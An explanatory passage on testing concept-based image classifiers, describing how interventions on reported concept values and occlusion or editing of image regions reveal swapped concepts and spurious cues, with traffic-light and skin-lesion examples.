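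Interventions test how the predictor uses the concepts. The engineer replaces reported values with the true ones and checks whether the class predictions improve. If replacing all the values makes predictions worse, the predictor may rely on leaked information, or the annotations may contain errors. The pedestrian swap shows up only when the engineer replaces one value at a time. Correcting only "pedestrian" at a red light makes the car drive on, but the car still stops if the engineer corrects every value. Neither kind of intervention can detect an error in a concept that the predictor ignores, although that concept may matter if someone reuses it in another rule.

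The last test covers parts of the image to find which ones each concept depends on. If covering the pedestrian changes "red light" but not "pedestrian", the engineer has found the swap. If covering the background changes "irregular border", the encoder is using something other than the border. This test can find a spurious cue even when all the held-out images contain it and accuracy looks high. However, an encoder could depend on the right part of the image but use the wrong property, such as the colour of a lesion's edge instead of its shape. Covering part of an image can also change the encoder's output just because the resulting picture is unnatural. Some concepts, such as asymmetry, depend on the whole lesion rather than one part of it. For these, the engineer can edit the image instead, for example by mirroring one half of a lesion to make it symmetric, and check that only "asymmetry"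 changes.
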